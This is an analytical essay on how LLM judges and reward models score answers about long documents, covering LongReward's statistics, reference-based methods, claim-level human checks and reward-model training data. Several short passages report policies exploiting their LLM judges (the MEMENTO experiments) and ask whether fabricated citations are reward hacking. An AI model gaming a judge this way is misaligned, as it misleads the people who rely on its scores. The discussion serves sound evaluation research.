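| LongReward without completeness | 57.8 |
| Reward model that ignores the document | 58.3 |
| GLM-4 reading everything and comparing the pair | 57.1 |

Zhang and colleagues don't say who rated the pairs. In a separate comparison of two models, two of the researchers did the rating, and they first scored each response on LongReward's four qualities by the same principles as the judge. If the raters of the 464 pairs worked the same way, the test shows how well GLM-4 applies those principles, which is a narrower question than whether LongReward picks the answers users would want.

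It is also unclear how high the agreement could have been. *LongAlign* reports a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.694 between people's scores on LongBench-Chat. Without ties, this would mean two people put about 85 percent of pairs in the same order. People would probably agree less often on the 464 pairs, because two responses from one model tend to be closer in quality.

### How much of the difference is chance

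If the pairs were independent, the standard error of an agreement rate p over n pairs would be

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The standard error for LongReward is 2.2 points, which gives a 95 percent interval of about 62 to 70.5 percent. The true uncertainty is larger because there are about nine pairs per question, and a method that misreads one document may get most of that document's pairs wrong. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated standard errors that account for this kind of grouping. On two tests with several questions per passage, they were 1.1 and 3 times as large as standard errors that treat every question as independent.

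If each question has m pairs and results on the same question have correlation ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of roughly √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). Even a ρ of 0.1 widens LongReward's interval to 60–72 percent.

LongReward leads the blind reward model by 7.9 points, or about 37 pairs. Both methods judged the same pairs, which makes the comparison more precise if they tend to err on the same ones. If we assume a correlation of 0.3 between their results and make the same allowance for grouping, the lead could be between about 1 and 15 points. So LongReward is probably better than the blind model, but how much better is very uncertain. The blind model's 1.2-point lead over GLM-4 reading everything could easily be due to chance.

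The effects of removing helpfulness or logicality are also weak evidence. Without helpfulness, LongReward got 14 fewer pairs right. If the removal changed 60 verdicts, chance would typically produce a net change of about 8 in either direction. With either faithfulness or completeness removed, LongReward got 39 fewer pairs right, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

These two scores are the only ones that depend on the document, and LongReward seems to need both. When either was removed, it agreed with people no more often than the blind reward model did. The two scores may offset each other's biases. Short, safe responses tend to score well on faithfulness and long, detailed ones on completeness, so using only one score could favor responses that are too thin or too padded. Part of the drop without faithfulness may come from ties. The remaining three scores appear to be whole numbers,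 so their averages tie more often, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain how they counted ties.

They also did not test other weights for the four scores. The best weights may change as a model improves. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company collected new human ratings of its model's conversations every two weeks. Coverage of the request mattered most to raters' overall preference while the model was weak, but as the model improved, coverage mattered less and focus mattered more. These were ordinary conversations, but a fixed weight of one quarter for completeness could become outdated in the same way.

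### Why reading everything did worse

LongReward and the paired comparison both used GLM-4, so the 9.1-point gap between them comes from the procedure. Zhang and colleagues conclude that language models struggle to distinguish similar long-document responses when judging them directly.

The two procedures differ in more than how much text the judge reads at once. LongReward also scores responses one at a time, uses a separate prompt for each quality and includes scored examples. A test in which GLM-4 read the whole document and gave the four scores separately would have shown how much of the gain comes from splitting the document.

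When training on short conversations, Reflection AI found that comparing pairs of responses worked better than scoring each one alone. Individual scores for responses to the same prompt used only about a quarter of the available range, so they did little to distinguish the responses. This makes it less likely that the paired format caused GLM-4's problem and more likely that the long text did.

Stronger judges may need the pipeline less. GPT-5.6 read each document whole and chose the labelled response in more than 80 percent of Subramanian's sample from Long-RewardBench. That figure isn't comparable with 66.2 percent because the labels and response pairs are different. A fair test would run a current model with and without the pipeline on the same pairs, but nobody seems to have published one.

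### Is 65 percent agreement enough?

Zhang and colleagues defend their result by citing an observation from *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) that a reward model can guide reinforcement learning with about 65 percent agreement. In that study, the 32-billion-parameter reward model matched human preferences on 65 percent of pairs from a set of short Chinese prompts, and the 6-billion-parameter model matched them on 59 percent. After reinforcement learning, people preferred the 32-billion-parameter policy to its starting version in 30 percent of comparisons and the starting version in 15 percent. The rest were ties.

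This is evidence that 65 percent can be enough, but *ChatGLM-RLHF* didn't test for a threshold and calls the finding worth further exploration. The benefit also varied by task. In creative writing the trained model won 40 percent of comparisons and lost 8 percent, while in mathematics it won 16 percent and lost 14 percent. The researchers attribute this to human preferences leaning toward style and formatting. Answers about long documents are more like mathematics, since their quality depends on details that a reader has to check.

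There is a better argument for LongReward, which comes from how it builds training pairs. It samples ten responses to each question and keeps only those with the highest and lowest rewards. These differ more than two random responses do, so the label is right more often. As a rough model, let quality and reward follow normal distributions with correlation ρ. The reward then ranks a random pair correctly with probability

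½ + arcsin(ρ) / π

and 66.2 percent implies that ρ is about 0.49. Under the same assumptions, the response with the highest reward of ten is truly better than the one with the lowest about 88 percent of the time. For the blind reward model the figure is about 72 percent. A modest gain in agreement on random pairs can therefore remove more than half of the wrong labels in the training data.

The calculation assumes that errors are random, but some of LongReward's are probably systematic. If the search usually fails on statements that combine figures from distant pages, responses with such statements will repeatedly lose. More training data won't correct this, and the policy will learn to avoid such statements.

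Agreement with human preferences on a fixed set of responses also doesn't show how reliable a judge will be once a policy is trained on its scores. In early experiments for *MEMENTO* (2026), a method for training models to process long texts in stages, the policy often learned to exploit its LLM judge. The researchers then screened answers for hedging, ambiguity, special tokens and excessive length before the judge graded them. They also used a different, larger judge for the final evaluation so that exploits of the first judge wouldn't inflate the results.

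LongReward's training runs were less exposed to this. Zhang and colleagues sampled and scored all the responses before training with DPO, so the judge didn't score any new responses as the policy changed. Their trained models improved on long documents by about 5 points on average.

### What the calls cost

Zhang and colleagues name cost as a limitation of their method, which needs tens of model calls for each answer. The number follows from the procedure. Helpfulness, logicality, splitting the response and the final completeness judgment take one call each. Every statement needs a check and every large chunk an extraction, so a response with n statements about a document of T tokens takes

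n + 4 + T / 4,096

calls, with the last term rounded up. For ten statements about the water company's report, that makes 47.

The documents in their training set were 8,000 to 64,000 tokens long, so scoring a response with ten statements would take 16 to 30 calls. Scoring ten responses for each of the set's 10,000 documents would take 1.6 to 3 million calls.

The extracts for completeness depend on the document and the question but not on the response, so a developer can make them once and use them for all ten responses. For the water company's report, this lowers the total from 470 calls to 173. The judge would then read the report only once, plus the prompts and about 6,400 tokens of retrieved chunks per response. A pipeline with many calls doesn't necessarily cost more than one with fewer. A judge that compared all 45 possible pairs, reading the whole report each time, would process about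 6 million tokens, unless its provider could reuse the processed document between calls.

Smaller judges could also save money where the task is simple enough. Yu and colleagues reward useful quotations, using a fixed model to score each one, and they tried scoring models with 1.7, 4 and 32 billion parameters. An 8-billion-parameter policy rose from 26.6 percent before this training to 34.6 percent with the smallest scorer, 36.2 percent with the middle one and 36.8 percent with the largest, so the smallest scorer was enough for most of the gain. But checking whether a passage supports a paraphrased statement is harder than scoring a quotation.

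Zhang and colleagues hoped to cut the cost by training a smaller reward model on their preference data. Tang and colleagues later did something similar, using a strong model's judgments of selected chunks to train reward models that read the full text.

### Ranking responses around a reference answer

*S2L-RM* (short-to-long reward modeling), a method from 2024, scores answers without using the document. It lets a reward model built for short texts judge answers about long ones, but it requires a reference answer to each question.

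The first step uses a factual verifier to compare each response y with the reference y*. The verifier keeps only responses that lie within a "trust region" around the reference, meaning that they don't stray too far from it factually. In the second step, a reward model scores the remaining responses from the question, the reference and the response. In symbols, with V for factual agreement and t for the limit of the region:

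keep y if V(y, y*) ≥ t, then rank by r(q, y*, y)

This division of labor makes sense because short-context reward models are reasonably good at judging clarity and relevance, and fail on long documents mainly because they can't check facts. Once the verifier has removed the factually doubtful responses, the reward model mostly has to judge clarity and relevance.

For the water company, the reference would include the rise from 48 to 54 million euros and both causes. The verifier should reject A because it gives the figure as 60 million. B would pass, and the reward model would rank it against other correct responses, perhaps scoring a less flat one higher. But if the pipeline discards A, no training pair will contain the wrong figure as the losing response. A policy trained on the remaining pairs would learn which correct answers people like, but much less about avoiding incorrect ones.

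The experiments with *S2L-RM* were preliminary, and the conclusion that it labels preferences accurately needs more support. *LongAlign* provides some indirect support. It had GPT-4 score answers to the LongBench-Chat questions using the question, a human-written reference answer and a few scored examples, but not the document. GPT-4's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.844 with human scores, slightly above the 0.817 between human scorers. However, LongBench-Chat left out very open-ended questions so that a reference answer would be enough for scoring.

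This restriction is consistent with the results of Kumar and colleagues, who found that a reference helped their judge on questions with one right answer but not on summaries. A trust region around a single reference summary would have the same weakness.

LongReward can score a response to a new question about a new document without a reference answer, but it depends on the search and on the judge's ability to recognise relevant text in each chunk. A retrieval error may affect only one statement in one response, while an error in a reference answer affects every response to that question. If the reference writer had overlooked the note on page 171, the verifier would keep A and reject B every time. Such errors are a concern because many reference answers in long-document datasets, including those in LongReward's own fine-tuning data, come from language models.

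### Pipelines since 2025

Several later training methods rely even more heavily on reference answers. *QwenLong-L1* (2025) scores a response both by exact match with the reference and by an LLM judge that decides whether the two answers mean the same, then uses the higher score. The judge can credit correct answers that are worded differently, but it can't overrule an exact match, and any wrong answer it accepts gets the full reward. In *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026), the judge for some of the training tasks likewise compares only the final answer with a standard one and returns 1 or 0.

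These judges take little compute and don't have to process a long input. They suit questions with short answers but don't check whether the rest of a response is faithful. A reward for the final answer also gives a model little guidance on finding evidence. If an answer requires four passages and a model finds each with a probability of 30 percent, independently of the others, it finds all four less than 1 percent of the time and seldom gets a reward to learn from. *LongRLVR* tries to fix this with a separate reward for selecting the right parts of the context.

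Other methods stay closer to LongReward's separate checks. *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026) uses a 30-billion-parameter judge to run several pass-or-fail checks on a response's consistency and on whether the supplied documents support its citations. The average of these checks is the policy's reward. The published results use one overall verdict instead, which avoids reporting progress when a response raises its average but still contains a serious error. The researchers also checked the judge against human annotations. However, the method uses passages that a search has already retrieved, so it leaves out the step where LongReward is most likely to fail.

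*SoLoPO* (2025) creates preference pairs from compressed versions of long texts, then trains the model to carry those preferences over to the full versions. The judge doesn't have to search the full text for evidence, but the compressed text must contain everything needed to choose between the responses.

The recent method most similar to LongReward is used in training Beam, an open-weight model that Reflection AI described in November 2026. One judge checks that a response addresses every part of the request, using a reference answer as a guide. A second checks every claim against the supplied context, following the method of FACTS Grounding. Together they measure much the same things as LongReward's completeness and faithfulness scores. The company creates long inputs by combining 2 to 40 documents on one topic, then writes questions that require several of them. It doesn't report how often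 the claim-level judge agrees with people.

Reflection AI also writes that judges become less reliable as the input grows, and it built a second set of tasks that needs no judge. For each task, a SQL query on a database computes the correct answer and identifies the facts behind it. The pipeline then writes those facts into documents, surrounds them with distractors and asks the model the question that the query answers. Looking up a row in the database corresponds to finding a passage in the documents, and using its value in another lookup corresponds to following a chain of evidence.

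A version for the water company would store the original spending figures and the correction as separate entries. The query would return 54 million euros, and a fixed rule could reject A without reading the report. Such a reward has no retrieval errors, however long the documents are. But it only works for answers that a database query can compute, and the user also asked why spending rose. Checking whether a response explains the causes properly, or whether a digest represents the report fairly, still requires a judge that can handle the text.

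## Human checks of claims about books, reports and codebases

Labels on individual claims show which statements a judge gets wrong, unlike a measure of how often the judge and a person prefer the same response. People who already know the document can provide these labels with fairly little effort.

For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) recruited 14 people who had read, for enjoyment, novels published in 2023 or 2024. Because the novels were recent, language models were unlikely to have been trained on them or on summaries of them. Five models summarised 26 of these novels, which average 121,000 tokens, and GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims. The readers marked each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, and quoted evidence where they could. They took about 11 hours to check all five summaries of a novel and were paid $200 for doing so.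 By comparison, OpenAI's labelers had needed more than 12 hours just to read a book. The whole dataset cost $5,200, or $40 per summary.

About half of the unfaithful claims took some inference to refute. Only 37 percent contradicted something the book states directly.

### Automatic raters on the same claims

Kim and colleagues then had language models rate 723 of the claims, one at a time, from seven of the shorter novels. Readers had marked 654 of these as faithful and 69 as unfaithful. The published results are F1 scores for each label, and the two scores together determine how many claims a rater flagged. If it flags f claims, of which x really are unfaithful, then

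F1 (unfaithful) = 2x / (f + 69)

F1 (faithful) = 2(654 − f + x) / (1,377 − f)

Solving for f and x gives the counts in the last two columns, assuming that the rater gave a verdict on every claim.

| Rater and evidence | F1 (unfaithful) | Unfaithful claims flagged, of 69 | Faithful claims flagged, of 654 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, no evidence | 0.167 | 55 | 534 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, the reader's quotations | 0.259 | 57 | 315 |
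| GPT-4 Turbo, five passages found by keyword search | 0.249 | 41 | 219 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, whole book | 0.386 | 28 | 48 |
| Claude 3 Opus, whole book | 0.582 | 41 | 31 |

Retrieval reduced accuracy mostly by making the rater reject true claims. GPT-4 Turbo flagged a third of the faithful claims when given five passages, against 7 percent when given the whole book. But it also caught more of the unfaithful claims with the passages, so the whole book seems to have made it more likely to accept claims in general, as well as giving it more information. Even the quotations that readers had picked out led to 315 false complaints, probably because a short quotation makes sense only to someone who remembers the scene.

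Claude 3 Opus did best, but 31 of the 72 claims it flagged as unfaithful were faithful. The share of wrong flags rises as summaries become more faithful. Only about 2 percent of the claims in Claude 3 Opus's own summaries were unfaithful, and at that rate about four in five flags from a rater with the same error rates would be wrong. Such a rater would mainly penalize true statements that are hard to confirm.

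Omissions, which claim-by-claim checks miss, were also common. In their general comments, readers noted important omissions in 52 percent of Claude 3 Opus's summaries and up to 85 percent of those by other models.

### Claims in pairs

Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024), in *One Thousand and One Pairs*, built a harder test called NoCha. For $3,330, they collected 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 novels, mostly from 2023 and 2024. Each pair has a true claim and a false one about the same event or character. A model receives the whole novel, 127,000 tokens on average, with one claim at a time. It gets credit for a pair only if it labels both claims correctly, so guessing gives 25 percent. When other people who had read the books checked 152 claims, they agreed with 148 of the labels.

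GPT-4o did best, at 55.8 percent, and none of the five open-weight models beat guessing. GPT-4o labelled 77.5 percent of the true claims and 75.9 percent of the false ones correctly. If its two verdicts in a pair were independent, it would get both right with probability

0.775 × 0.759 = 0.588

which is slightly more than it managed. A judge that found the decisive evidence would usually get both claims right, and its pair score would be close to 76 percent. GPT-4o's verdicts therefore don't look like the result of finding that evidence and applying it to both claims.

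The models' explanations support this interpretation. Three of the researchers took books they had read and checked the reasons the models gave for correct labels. The reasons were wrong for 17 percent of Claude 3 Opus's correct labels, 22 percent of GPT-4o's and 66 percent of Gemini 1.5 Flash's.

Distractor text made some models much less accurate. Karpinska and colleagues tested this with four collections of short stories, giving each model either the relevant story (about 21,000 tokens) or the whole collection (about 129,000). Claude 3 Opus's pair accuracy was up to 44.5 points lower with the whole collection, while the Gemini models' accuracy fell only slightly.

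### Motive, chronology and whole plots

For 121 of the pairs, annotators recorded how much of the book a reader needs to check the claims. The table gives pair accuracy in percent. The excerpts average 285 words, and 50 of them make up about 17 percent of a book.

| Evidence needed | Share of pairs | Six closed models, whole book | GPT-4o, 5 excerpts | GPT-4o, 50 excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One or two sentences | 12.4 | 59.8 | 46.7 | 73.3 |
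| One continuous passage | 39.7 | 47.6 | 22.9 | 45.8 |
| The whole book | 47.9 | 41.6 | 25.9 | 41.4 |

Retrieval suits the claims in the first row, but that row contains only 15 pairs. On claims about the whole book, GPT-4o did no better than guessing when given five excerpts. Over all 1,001 pairs, the same setup labelled 90 percent of the false claims correctly but only 34 percent of the true ones. GPT-4o mostly answered "false" when the excerpts didn't show whether a claim was true, which is the same error as in FABLES.

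A true claim about a character's motive can be wrongly rejected because the scene it describes does not contain the reason. In a crime novel by Benjamin Stevenson, a publisher apologises to the narrator because he believes one of his authors gave the narrator a bad review. The narrator doesn't understand the apology at the time, and the book only implies the reason later. A search for the apology would find the scene but not the motive. GPT-4o had the whole book and still rejected the claim, on the grounds that the apology is "not directly linked to the review".

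Claims about chronology are hard to check for a different reason. One false claim about the same novel is that hints of how the first victim dies do not appear until chapter 11. A judge would have to read all ten earlier chapters to confirm a claim like this, but needs only one early hint to refute it. In this case, the narrator remarks early on that the inspiration for the book would come from a drink with the victim, who is later poisoned. The remark shares no words with the claim, and only someone who knows the ending would recognize it as a hint. GPT-4o labelled the claim correctly but relied on an irrelevant passage about a bloodied handprint.

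Other claims depend on a revelation that changes what earlier scenes mean. One example on the NoCha website is the claim that a character called Nusis can't work out what type of portal a "reagents key" opens. The claim is true because the object is really the cure for a poison. A search for Nusis, portals and keys would tend to return scenes in which characters still think it is a key. Claims about themes or style may have no suitable passage. One reader who worked for Kim and colleagues wrote "I could recite the entire book" about such a claim.

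### Newer tests on books

All these scores come from 2024 models, and current ones would probably do much better. However, a higher score on NoCha would be hard to interpret. *PRELUDE* (2025), another test on long narratives, points out that newer models inevitably become familiar with NoCha's books as training data grows. *CLIPPER* (2025) adds 1,000 pairs from 53 books and at least separates claims about single chapters (half the pairs) from claims about whole books.

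In *VeriTrail*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) address the retrieval problem for texts that a model has produced in several stages. They regenerated summaries of 22 of the FABLES novels, kept every intermediate summary, and collected labels for 734 claims. Their method first checks a claim against the summaries the model used to write the final text. A language model picks out every sentence that strongly implies the claim is true or false, and a second step gives a verdict. The method then checks the claim against the inputs to those summaries, and so on down to the novel.

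If one stage finds no support for a claim, the next stage covers the inputs of every summary already checked, including those that yielded no evidence. This reduces the risk of rejecting a true claim because of one missed sentence. Metropolitansky and Larson report that the method beat the alternatives they tried on these claims and on 560 more about a collection of 1,479 news articles. The method could also catch an error like the marriage proposal in OpenAI's summary of *Pride and Prejudice*. A response written in one step has no intermediate texts, so the method has to select sentences directly from the source.

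### Grounding in reports

FACTS Grounding uses documents from fields such as finance, medicine and law. Three LLM judges first check whether a response addresses the request, and it fails only if all three reject it. Each judge then checks whether the document supports every claim, and the final score averages their verdicts.

Jacovi and colleagues compared the grounding judges with human labels on about 400 responses. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (December 2025) did the same for two newer judges, with a slightly changed judge prompt and a different set of 320 responses. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the precision and recall it reports.

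| Judge | Ungrounded responses it passed (%) | Grounded responses it rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45 | 11 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 32 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51 | 17 |
| GPT-5 | 32 | 27 |

The newer judges are better than the table suggests, because the second set was harder. On that set, they scored a macro-F1 of about 65, compared with 53 to 60 for the three older judges with the original prompt. But people had accepted 79 percent of those responses, so a judge that accepted every response would have agreed with people more often than GPT-5 (72 percent) or Gemini 2.5 Flash (76 percent) did. Such a judge would be useless for training, so the benchmark's designers chose judges by macro-F1.

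Part of the trouble comes from failing a response for a single unsupported claim. If a judge wrongly rejects a supported claim with probability e, independently each time, it fails a fully grounded response of n claims with probability

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

For e = 0.1 and n = 5, that is 41 percent. A 10 percent error rate is realistic for a mid-sized judge. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), a study of how human labels for whole summaries relate to their individual sentences, an annotator labelled 492 sentences from 100 summaries. The open model Qwen3-32B disagreed with the annotator on 10 to 14 percent of them, depending on the dataset, and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on up to 29 percent. Averaging over statements, as LongReward does, reduces the effect of each judge error, but it also reduces the penalty for a real error in the response.

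Using several judges helps here mainly because each has its own bias. On the public questions, GPT-4o passed 50 percent of the responses by OpenAI's o1-preview, while Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 69 percent of them. Models also rated their own responses about 3 percent higher than other models' responses. The benchmark's writers avoided questions that need mathematics, logical reasoning, expert knowledge or an interpretation of the author's intent, so its scope is narrower than its subject matter implies. A request for the percentage rise in the water company's maintenance spending might not have qualified.

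These checks are still needed even though writing models have improved. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites a leaderboard by the company Vectara on which the newest models as of October 2026 had hallucination rates of 6.5 to 19.2 percent, even when given the source document.

### Catching an error for the right reason

A judge can reject a bad answer for the wrong reason. In their November 2026 study of outdated internet standards, Shah and colleagues therefore counted an error as caught only if the judge's reason was that a newer standard had replaced the cited one. In a pilot where Gemini 3.1 Pro was given only the citation, it found some fault with all 24 outdated answers but gave the right reason for 11.

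A judge's reasons for objecting matter even more when the answer is correct. When given both texts but no register, Gemini objected to 22 of 48 answers that cited the current standard, and Claude Opus 4.5 objected to 19. None of these objections was that the standard was out of date. Counting every objection as a false alarm would make both judges seem poor at checking dates.

Another control kept the answer but moved the date in the question back to when the old standard was in force. In the pilot, the open model Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of 48 outdated citations, about as many as the best judges. It also flagged 43 of the 48 answers that were correct on the earlier date, so it was apparently flagging old citations regardless of the date in the question. Adding two worked examples to the prompt cut those false alarms to 5.

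Shah and colleagues also tested whether the judges had detected the conflict between the incomplete register and the texts, by adding "record conflict" to the reasons a judge could give. Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 outdated citations that the register missed, GPT-5.5 for 2, Gemma for 3 and Claude for none. So Gemini had often failed to report the conflict because the reply format had no option for it, but there is no sign that this was often true of the other three.

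The publisher of the standards keeps an index that establishes which ones are current. A second case study, on Indian rules for rooftop solar power, had no such index, and AI helped to build both the record and the answer key. Human reviewers reached a different outcome on 18 of 60 candidate cases. A person applying the scoring rule agreed with the automatic scorer on 70 percent of replies, but the plan had required 95 percent. Shah and colleagues base no conclusions on this case study, and its results are a reason to be cautious about labels for regulations and contracts when no expert has checked those labels.

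### Citation verifiers

A citation verifier checks whether a cited source supports the statement attached to it, which is one step of judging faithfulness. Recent verifiers catch obvious errors but miss many subtle ones. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested 14 model configurations on legal citations. Each caught at least 93 percent of the easy errors, but only 52 to 83 percent of the hard ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 83 percent of the hard errors and wrongly flagged 12 percent of good citations. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly flagged only 5 percent of good citations but caught 54 percent of the hard errors.

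Reasoning raised the share of hard errors that GPT-5.4 caught from 64 to 82 percent, with almost no change in false alarms. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026), which sorts errors in scientific citations into nine types, likewise found that models struggle most with the types that depend on meaning, and that reasoning helps most with these. These gains are much larger than GPT-5.6's gain from reasoning on Long-RewardBench.

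Claims with several parts are one source of subtle errors. *When Verification Fails* (2026) found that models tend to accept a claim once its most prominent part has support. A NoCha claim about a novel by Nora Roberts is false only because it describes a man as the cousin of the wrong character. A verifier might accept Response A for the same reason, since storms did contribute to the rise in spending.

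Disagreement between human annotators limits how precisely anyone can measure whether claims are supported. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two annotators agreed on 87.8 percent of 49 claims. Three LLM judges agreed with one annotator on 90 to 95 percent of a separate sample, while GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that the other annotator had considered supported. The researchers attributed this to the model's stricter standard for overstatement. Using models instead of people to label claims avoids such disputes, but the results then show agreement with models rather than with people. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) found no statistically clear difference between eight verifiers on factual support, but its labels came from a panel of six LLM judges.

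A checking method that works on one collection can also fail on the next. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), an automatic verifier matched blind human labels on only 46 percent of a sample. It couldn't distinguish an invented work from one missing from its databases, or assess whether a real work supported the claim. The researchers had a language model with web search recheck the doubtful cases. They accepted the verifier's "real" verdicts without review, a step that had passed validation on earlier data but failed on the new citations.

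*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) starts from the fact that the measured rate of unsupported citations depends on the verifier. It uses human labels to set a threshold that catches at least a share 1 − α of the unsupported ones. The usual way to do this is to sort the verifier's scores for n citations that people have labelled unsupported, from lowest to highest, and flag every new citation whose score is no higher than the k-th, where

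k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

With the 69 unfaithful claims from FABLES and α = 0.1, k would be 63. The guarantee does not limit false alarms, and a poor verifier would have to flag nearly everything to meet it. The guarantee also requires new citations to resemble the labelled ones, which is doubtful once a policy has trained against the verifier.

### Answers about codebases

There is little evidence on how well judges assess answers about whole repositories. Long-RewardBench includes 100 pairs about code, but their labels come from an automatic metric rather than from developers who know the programs. Shah and colleagues cite related work by Liu and Gao (2026) on language models that search code for security flaws. The models found fewer flaws when given an analysis tool's false report that the code was safe, and instructions in the prompt didn't reliably undo the effect. This resembles the judges'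 trust in an incomplete register.

A judge can run code, which isn't possible with a novel or a report. Suppose the water company's billing software has 2,000 source files, and a user asks what happens when the same meter reading arrives twice. A response says the customer gets only one bill because the database rejects duplicates. Sending the same reading twice to a test copy would settle whether the customer gets one bill in that case. If the response says the program never bills twice, one failure would refute it, but no number of successful runs would rule out a rare failure that depends on timing.

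A tester can check the explanation by switching off the database rule and sending the reading again. If the customer still gets only one bill, the rule can't be the whole explanation. Running the program once isn't enough, because some other function may remove the duplicate before it reaches the database.

The same technique could produce labels for a balanced test without a human reader, however large the repository. A tester would change one line in a distant file so that a claim about the program's behaviour becomes false, run both versions to confirm this, and ask a judge whether the claim is true of each version.

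Running the program can't show why the developers made a design choice, such as putting a queue between the meters and the database. A test could show that the queue helps with sudden bursts of readings, but the developers may have added it to meet a rule on record keeping. The reason may be in a design note or a comment on an old change, which a judge can check as it would check a report. If only the developers remember the reason, someone has to ask them, because they already know the material, like the readers in FABLES.

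## Training data for reward models that read long documents

The readers in FABLES could label claims quickly because they already knew the books. Training a reward model takes thousands of labelled examples, and finding such a reader for each document is impractical, so language models supply nearly all the labels. These models are least reliable on the longest documents, where developers most need a trained reward model.

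Wrong labels also distort what the reward model learns. If a labeller reverses a share ε of the pairs at random, a preference that people hold with probability P appears in the training data with frequency

P′ = ε + (1 − 2ε) · P

Suppose people would prefer response B to response A 90 percent of the time. If 10 percent of the labels are reversed at random, B wins 82 percent of the time in the data, and if 35 percent are reversed, it wins 62 percent. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between the two responses' scores falls from 2.2 to 1.5 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. A reward model trained on labels that become less accurate as documents get longer would therefore give smaller score differences on long documents, even if it still ranked the responses correctly. Systematic errors are worse, because a labeller that usually overlooks corrections would teach the model to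 prefer responses like A.

### Judging a short text, training on a long one

LongRM, the training method that Tang and colleagues released with Long-RewardBench, collects judgments made on short texts and attaches them to long ones. Weaker models first answer a question from a long context, with the context and sampling varied so that the answers differ in quality. The pipeline then keeps only the critical chunks, those needed to judge the answers. A stronger model reads these chunks with the question, a reference answer and a response, and writes an analysis and a score. Finally, the pipeline puts the discarded text back until the context reaches its target length, up to 131,072 tokens, and keeps the analysis and score.

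For the water company's report, the critical chunks would be pages 38, 95, 120 and 171, which total about 2,700 tokens. The scoring guide for faithfulness gives 4 points to a response that uses only a small part of the evidence correctly, 6 to one that uses most of it but misses something crucial, and 10 to one that uses all of it correctly. Response A uses the table and the storm damage but misses the correction and the contractors' rates, so it might get 5. Response B gets 10. The pipeline then restores the other pages, except for a few that exceed the limit, and the reward model must learn to give the same scores from the restored report. Its training prompt leaves out the scoring guide, so it must learn the standard from the scores.

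The method assumes that the restored text, or padding, contains nothing that would change the verdict. If c_r stands for the critical chunks, R for the responses and J for the verdict, then

J(q, c_r, R) = J(q, c, R)

The assumption fails if the pipeline misses evidence. Even a search that independently found each passage 95 percent of the time would find all four only 81 percent of the time. If it missed page 171, a judge relying on the chunks would prefer A. The padding would then restore the note, and the example would train the reward model to ignore it. Giving the judge a reference answer reduces this risk if the reference is correct.

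The padding can also support a statement that the chunks do not. Response A includes a sentence about the company's strategy, which may be accurate. Because the judge must rely only on the chunks, it could mark the sentence as unsupported. That mark would be wrong once the padding puts the strategy chapter back in the context.

Padding from unrelated documents is safer, though easier to dismiss.

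### What the examples require a reader to do

Some of Tang and colleagues' training examples resemble the task of judging responses grounded in long documents. These are questions whose answers need several passages, and they come from LongMIT, a public dataset of such questions. The other examples require less reading.

In the summary examples, one passage sits between marker tags inside a longer document. The judge is prompted to score a summary of that passage and ignore everything outside the tags. This teaches a model to find the tags and compare two fairly short texts, but not to judge a forty-page digest, whose content has to be selected from a whole report.

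The safety examples hide a short exchange in a long neutral text, and the judge has to score the safety of the response, not of the context. The code examples place a snippet in a large, unrelated codebase and concern only that snippet. These examples may help a model follow instructions when the input is long, but they don't require it to connect distant passages.

| Type of example | Supervised stage | Preference stage |
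|---|---|---|
| Questions needing several passages | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| Summaries | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Safety | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Chat | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Code | 500 | 300 |
| General preference pairs with short prompts | – | 80,000 |
| Reported tokens | 2.43 billion | 1.32 billion |

The 11,500 examples of the supervised stage would contain at most 1.51 billion tokens at 131,072 tokens each, so the figure of 2.43 billion must include text counted more than once or data missing from the list. Training one model took at most 36 hours on eight A100 processors, which is little compute by the standards of the field.

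### Two stages of training

In the supervised stage, the model learns to reproduce the stronger model's analysis and score from the full context. Tang and colleagues intend this stage to teach existing reward models to follow the required format on long inputs, and general language models to evaluate responses.

The preference stage addresses explanations that contradict the verdict. It raises the probability of a good evaluation J⁺, consisting of an explanation and a verdict, relative to V bad ones:

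L = −E log σ( (β / |J⁺|) · log π(J⁺ | q, c, R) − (β / (V · |J⁻|)) · Σⱼ log π(Jⱼ⁻ | q, c, R) − γ )

Here |J| is the length of an evaluation in tokens, so long explanations aren't penalised for their length. V is 2. Unlike the DPO loss, this loss doesn't use a starting model π₀, which avoids running a second model over very long inputs. γ sets the margin by which the good evaluation should outscore the bad one.

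Tang and colleagues give β = 0.5 and γ = 2.5 in their main text but the reverse in their list of settings. The list is almost certainly right. The term inside σ reaches zero when the average log-probability per token is γ/β higher for the good evaluation than for a bad one. This means the geometric average of the token probabilities would have to be about 148 times as high for the good evaluation with the values in the main text, but 1.2 times as high with those in the list.

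The pipeline collects good and bad evaluations by having several strong reward models score each response separately and explain their scores. For example, five models might score response A at 4, 4, 4, 8 and 9, and response B at 9, 9, 9, 6 and 5. The most common scores are 4 for A and 9 for B, so B becomes the preferred response. An explanation from the majority becomes the good evaluation, and those from the other two models become the bad ones. The pipeline drops cases without a clear consensus.

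This procedure selects for agreement with the majority, not for consistency between explanation and verdict. A dissenter who gives A a 9 and praises its clear structure is wrong but consistent. Separate scoring probably does reduce contradictions, because each explanation has to justify only one score.

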